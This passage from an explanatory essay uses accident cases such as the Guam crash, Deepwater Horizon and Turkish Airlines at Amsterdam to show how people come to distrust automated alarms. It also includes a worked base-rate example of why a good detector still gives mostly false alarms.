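In other accidents, people had silenced a warning long before they needed it. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the misuse and disuse of automation describes several cases, including a collision near Baltimore in January 1987. Conrail locomotives passed a stop signal and entered the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and sixteen people died. Somebody had taped over the device that should have sounded a warning in the Conrail cab, and inspectors later found similar tampering in other cabs. Such a device also sounds when the crew has already seen the signal, so it can be a nuisance even when it is correct. Investigators blamed the accident mainly on the engineer's use of marijuana.

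The Federal Aviation Administration had largely disabled a warning system that controllers at Guam's airport needed. The system alerted them when an aircraft flew too low, but it produced many false alarms, so the agency set it to ignore nearly all the airspace within about 54 nautical miles. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to the airport, and 228 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that, without this change, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact. The Board listed the agency's decision as a contributing factor, but attributed the crash mainly to the way the captain flew the approach and to the other pilots' failure to monitor him.

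The April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed eleven people, is a more disputed case. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and let the crew on the bridge decide when to sound the alarm.

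These cases support the uptake claim more strongly than most experiments do, because the advice disappeared altogether. At Guam, even a controller who fully trusted the system could no longer use it.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

A long run of false alarms does not show that a detector is bad. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 landing approaches, ten of which are dangerously low. It detects 99 percent of the dangerous approaches and sounds a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe ones:

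true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9

share of alarms that are true = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) = 0.01

The system classifies 99 percent of approaches correctly, but 99 percent of its alarms are false because safe approaches outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one. Even a small error rate on safe approaches therefore produces far more false alarms than true ones.

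The nurse in the earlier example came to distrust her sepsis alarm after forty false alarms. If only 1 percent of alarms are true, the chance that forty in a row will be false is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. Her experience would be normal even with a good detector of a rare condition.

A controller would be right to expect the next alarm to be false, but that would not justify ignoring it. In the landing example, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Responding is worthwhile if the burden is less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, and telling a pilot to check the altitude takes only a few seconds. When no alarm sounds, the controller can place a great deal of trust in the system, since only about one such approach in a million is dangerous.

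People don't always respond this way, so a less sensitive detector can sometimes protect them better. Suppose engineers adjust the system so that it detects only 90 percent of dangerous approaches but sounds an alarm on just 0.01 percent of safe ones. It now gives nine true alarms and about ten false ones. If controllers respond to 90 percent of these alarms, they will act on about eight of the ten dangerous approaches, compared with about five if they respond to only half of the alarms from the more sensitive system. The best setting depends on how much false alarms reduce people's responses, which designers would have to measure.

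### When distrust should have spread

Too much trust can be as dangerous as too little. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter read −8 feet at an actual height of almost 2,000 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading and reduced the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to land. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glide path, and the aircraft lost speed until it stalled. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

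The crew relied on the autothrottle to maintain their speed and noticed too late that it hadn't. Dutch investigators found signs that the pilots knew about the altimeter's fault, but the pilots probably didn't know that the autothrottle used the altimeter's readings. It would have helped if distrust of the altimeter had spread to the autothrottle. People need to know which parts of a system share information to judge how far distrust should spread.

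### What an investigation can establish

Investigators can often reconstruct the sequence of events very accurately, and recordings sometimes reveal people's reasons. They are less able to establish causes, partly because the answer depends on how far back they look. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, Johnson points out that the German investigation's main timeline begins less than fourteen minutes before the collision, too late to include the planning of the maintenance work. He extended it to the start of the controllers' shift, more than three and a half hours earlier, and decided that even this was not early enough. Two of the investigators' 19 recommendations, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any of the causes they listed.

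The countries involved also disagreed about the causes, though they largely accepted the same sequence of events. In the appendices, Switzerland asked the investigators to add that the Tupolev had descended below the altitude its controller assigned. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on the failings of Swiss air traffic management. Each objection drew attention away from that country's own organisations.

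Accident reports also can't show how often distrust does harm, because investigators rarely write about flights on which nothing happened. A controller who ignored every alarm in the landing example would be right 99 times out of 100, and only the remaining case could lead to an accident report. To estimate the risk, researchers also need records of the uneventful cases, including those in which somebody was right to reject a warning.
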